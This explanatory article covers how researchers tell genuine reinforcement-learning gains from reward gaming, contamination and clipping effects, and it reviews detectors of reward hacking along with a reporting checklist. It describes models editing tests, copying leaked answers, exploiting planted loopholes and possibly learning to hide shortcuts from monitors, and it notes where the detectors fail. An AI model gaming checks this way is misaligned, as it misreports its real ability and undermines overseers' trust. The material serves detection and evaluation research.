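Two popular measures, response length and divergence from the starting model, are poor warnings of cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained matched models with and without a planted loophole, and both measures changed in much the same way whether or not the model was cheating.

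### Testing the finished model

The untrained model should first get its best prompt. Regrading saved outputs comes next because it needs no new responses. Tests that only sample from the untrained and trained models follow, using problems published after the model's training data ends and many tries per problem. Controls with format-only or random rewards come last, along with a repeat of the experiment on another model family, because they need new training.

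The table shows the result to expect if a single cause produced the whole gain. The columns for regrading, new problems, another family and many tries show what happens to the gain. The columns for the two control rewards show how much of the gain each control reproduces.

| Cause | Regrade both models | Format-only reward | Random reward | Another model family | Problems newer than the model | Many tries (pass@k) |
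|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Shrinks, as the starting score rises | Most of it | Little on average | Depends on that family's starting format | Stays | Shrinks |
| Accepted errors | Shrinks, as the final score falls | None | None | Depends on whether that family writes the trigger | Stays under the same checker | Shrinks; may reverse after regrading |
| Shortcuts | Shrinks only if the new grader tests the whole task | None | None | Depends on whether that family finds the shortcut | Stays while the shortcut is available | Often shrinks; may reverse on an altered task |
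| Clipping | Stays | Perhaps some | Most of it, but not without clipping | May vanish or reverse | Stays if the strengthened habit helps there | Shrinks or reverses |
| Contamination | Stays | Perhaps some | Perhaps some | Vanishes if that family never saw the benchmark | Vanishes | Shrinks |
| Real improvement | Stays | None | None | Usually stays, though its size varies | Stays | Stays for new abilities, shrinks for better reliability |

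Every column has at least two rows with similar entries, so the pattern across a row matters more than any one cell. For example, gains from clipping and contamination both survive regrading and may both appear under random rewards. Testing on new problems is the best way to separate them. Shortcuts are the hardest to identify because a copied solution passes an ordinary regrade. Often the only test that exposes them is a changed version of the task, such as one with the objects renamed.

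New problems have to match the old ones in difficulty and style, or a smaller gain on them may only mean that they are harder. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new, because exam writers reuse old problems.

### An invented run

Suppose researchers carefully choose a prompt for an untrained model, and training then raises the model's score from 50% to 76% on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, some of them multiple-choice. They get these results.

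| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| Regraded | 57% | 73% | 16 |
| Regraded, multiple-choice options removed | 56% | 70% | 14 |
| Regraded, 200 newer problems without options | 45% | 54% | 9 |
| Regraded, pass@64 | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Regraded, another model family | 41% | 49% | 8 |
| Format-only reward | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Random reward with clipping, average of eight seeds | 50% | 55% | 5 |
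| Random reward without clipping, average of eight seeds | 50% | 51% | 1 |

Only regrading divides the gain exactly. A score equals the share of right answers, plus wrong answers that pass, minus right answers that fail. Before training, the checker wrongly failed 7% of responses and wrongly passed none. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 1% and wrongly passed 4%. So 6 points of the gain came from form, 4 came from wrong answers that passed, and the remaining 16 came from more right answers.

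Removing the answer options reduces the gain by 2 more points, which presumably came from better guessing. The gain is another 5 points smaller on newer problems, a difference that may be due to contamination. That leaves 9 of the 26 points (26 − 6 − 4 − 2 − 5 = 9).

The figures add up to the total only because each one is what remained after the one before it. Testing in a different order could give different figures. The control runs don't fit into this sum. Training on the format-only reward gained 10 points, rather than the 6 attributed to form, and clipping accounts for about 4 points of the random-reward gain. Using 10 for form and adding 4 for clipping would bring the total to 34.

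The parts of a gain attributed to each effect can add up to more or less than the whole gain, because a single success can have more than one cause. For example, a model may need both to remember a fact and to put its answer in a box to pass a problem. Removing either one loses the pass, so two tests count the same problem. If the model could have passed by either memory or a better method, removing only one of them changes nothing, and neither test counts the problem.

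The safest claim from this run is a gain of about 9 points on new problems. The pass@64 result suggests that the gain came mostly from greater reliability, and the gain in the other model family makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one model. Clipping might still have produced some of the 9 points by strengthening a habit that also helps on new problems. The researchers could check this by testing the random-reward models on the newer set.

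### How much of this could be chance?

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem drawn from some large pool, its score on *n* such problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a model's accuracy is about 2 points at 70% on 500 problems. At 40% on 30 problems, the size of an AIME benchmark, it is about 9 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 58%. Sampling 64 answers to each of the 30 problems removes much of the noise from the model's random choices, but the uncertainty from having only 30 problems remains.

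Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise, because only the problems where they differ contribute to the error. Suppose that, of the 200 newer problems in the invented run, the trained model solves 30 that the untrained model failed and fails 12 that the untrained model solved. The gain is 18 problems, or 9 points, with a standard error of about 3. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 5. The 5 points attributed to contamination are much less certain, because they are the difference between two gains, each with its own error. Their standard error is about 4, so the evidence for contamination in this run is weak.

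An audit that finds no mistaken passes still puts an upper bound on their rate. If a share *f* of passes are mistakes, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen passes is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *f* is 1%, so a clean audit of 300 passes makes a rate above about 1% unlikely. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes a clean audit of about 3,000 passes.

This arithmetic is valid only if the samples are independent, and errors tend to cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures among eight rollouts for the same prompt. If false passes cluster as strongly, 300 passes sampled at eight per prompt carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 4.6%. Auditing only one pass per prompt mostly avoids this.

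Even a good audit covers only the checkpoint sampled. A trigger present in 0.3% of passes has a 41% chance of being absent from a sample of 300 passes, and further training may then make it common, so the audit needs repeating at later checkpoints.

None of these errors includes the variation between training runs, so more test problems can't make up for too few seeds. The two exact-reward runs of Arunkumar and colleagues ended 0.067 apart, although the sampling error of the lower score was only 0.019. Gaming can vary even more between seeds. If half of all runs collapse, as in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiment on MATH, three runs will all avoid collapse one time in eight. Five clean runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 45%, and ten with a rate as high as 26%.

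### Can a program find the gamed responses?

Reading thousands of responses is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. An ordinary language-model judge may be enough to catch blatant gaming. Gabor and colleagues found that theirs was highly effective on unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little.

Subtle exploits are much harder to detect. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding sessions, some honest and others containing one or more of 54 kinds of exploit. After three engineers reviewed the sessions, 517 remained, 249 of them honest. The best detector, GPT-5.2, reached a macro-F1 of 0.45 when it judged one session at a time and 0.63 when it compared ten. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it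 over the honest and gamed classes. A score of 0.45 is below the 0.5 or so that a coin flip would get on a set this evenly divided. The detectors probably missed so many exploits because they were cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single sessions but missed most of the exploits.

Comparison suits GRPO, which already generates responses in groups. But the models were better at naming the exploit when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when 25% were, so the method is likely to be weakest once most responses game the check. The models were also much better at recognising mechanical exploits, such as edited tests, than ones that depend on context, such as leaked information. Their scores on the latter ranged from 0 to 0.4. They often excused an exploit because the user in the session had accepted the result.

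Another approach is to look for gaming in the model's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) compresses the activations into a smaller set of features with a sparse autoencoder, then uses a linear classifier to estimate at every token whether the model is gaming. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was between 0.76 and 0.96 for versions trained on at least some examples of gaming. The classifier was trained to distinguish a version fine-tuned on such examples from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, so it may be detecting the fine-tuning as much as the gaming. Nobody has shown that it would detect an exploit that a model learned by training against a checker.

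Wang and colleagues assume that taking a shortcut requires less reasoning than doing the task. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, force an answer each time, and measure the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. In an invented example, an honest response might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for an area of 0.33. A response that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. They treat a response as suspicious if its area is above the starting model's average.

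They tested this on models that had learned planted loopholes through reinforcement learning, such as an answer disguised as a problem number. In mathematics, the method's F1 score came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model reading the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In code, the figures were about 0.6 and below 0.1. Grouping the responses by score also let a language model identify the planted loophole.

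The measure is unreliable in some cases. A starting model that already games the check raises the threshold, and a model that goes on writing after it has found the answer appears to be gaming when it isn't. On multiple-choice questions, the model may barely use its working. A memorised answer should also produce a high score, since the model can give it at once, so the method may not distinguish contamination from gaming. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach the model to hide its shortcuts.

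*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs no checker. It measures how early in its working a model, if forced to answer, gives the same answer it eventually reaches. On 50 grade-school problems, a 3-billion-parameter model typically settled after 73% of its working, but after 3% when the prompt contained the answer. A response produced without the hint settled later than a hinted one in about 88% of random pairings (an AUROC of 0.878). This shows that the measurement works in an easy case, since the hint stayed in the prompt during the test and made an early match unsurprising. The experiment involved no training.

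Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 passes are gamed, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 gamed responses and 495 others, so about 14% of its flags are correct. An oracle would therefore find gaming much more often among the flagged responses than in a random sample, where 1% would be gamed, but the developer still needs the random sample to estimate how common gaming is.

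### What a study should report

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a list of what every study of this kind should report. Besides the details of the checker and grader, it asks for:

- false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- attacks on any language model used as a judge
- an oracle's score beside the training reward, for both the final and the best checkpoint
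- pass@k with pass@1, and several seeds or a measure of variance
- more than one model family, with random-reward and format-reward baselines
- benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for contamination
- results for each problem or category
- audited reference answers, and published code and verdicts

The request for results by problem comes from a study of training without labels. Pooled over three models, the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. The list also includes a warning against using entropy as a sign of health.

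It requires a random-reward baseline but not the clip fraction or a run without clipping, and the baseline is hard to interpret without them. It also doesn't require the untrained model's best prompt. It sets no minimum for the number of seeds or the size of an audit, so a study could comply with two seeds and 50 audited responses.

The evidence behind the list is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from one seed or one pairing of policy and judge. The survey includes no training studies of checkers for agents working on long tasks. Each item addresses an observed problem, but nobody has yet tested whether following the whole list makes a study's conclusions more reliable. The full set of controls could also make a large run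 several times more expensive, so developers of the biggest models will probably run the controls on smaller versions, where gaming may be less common.
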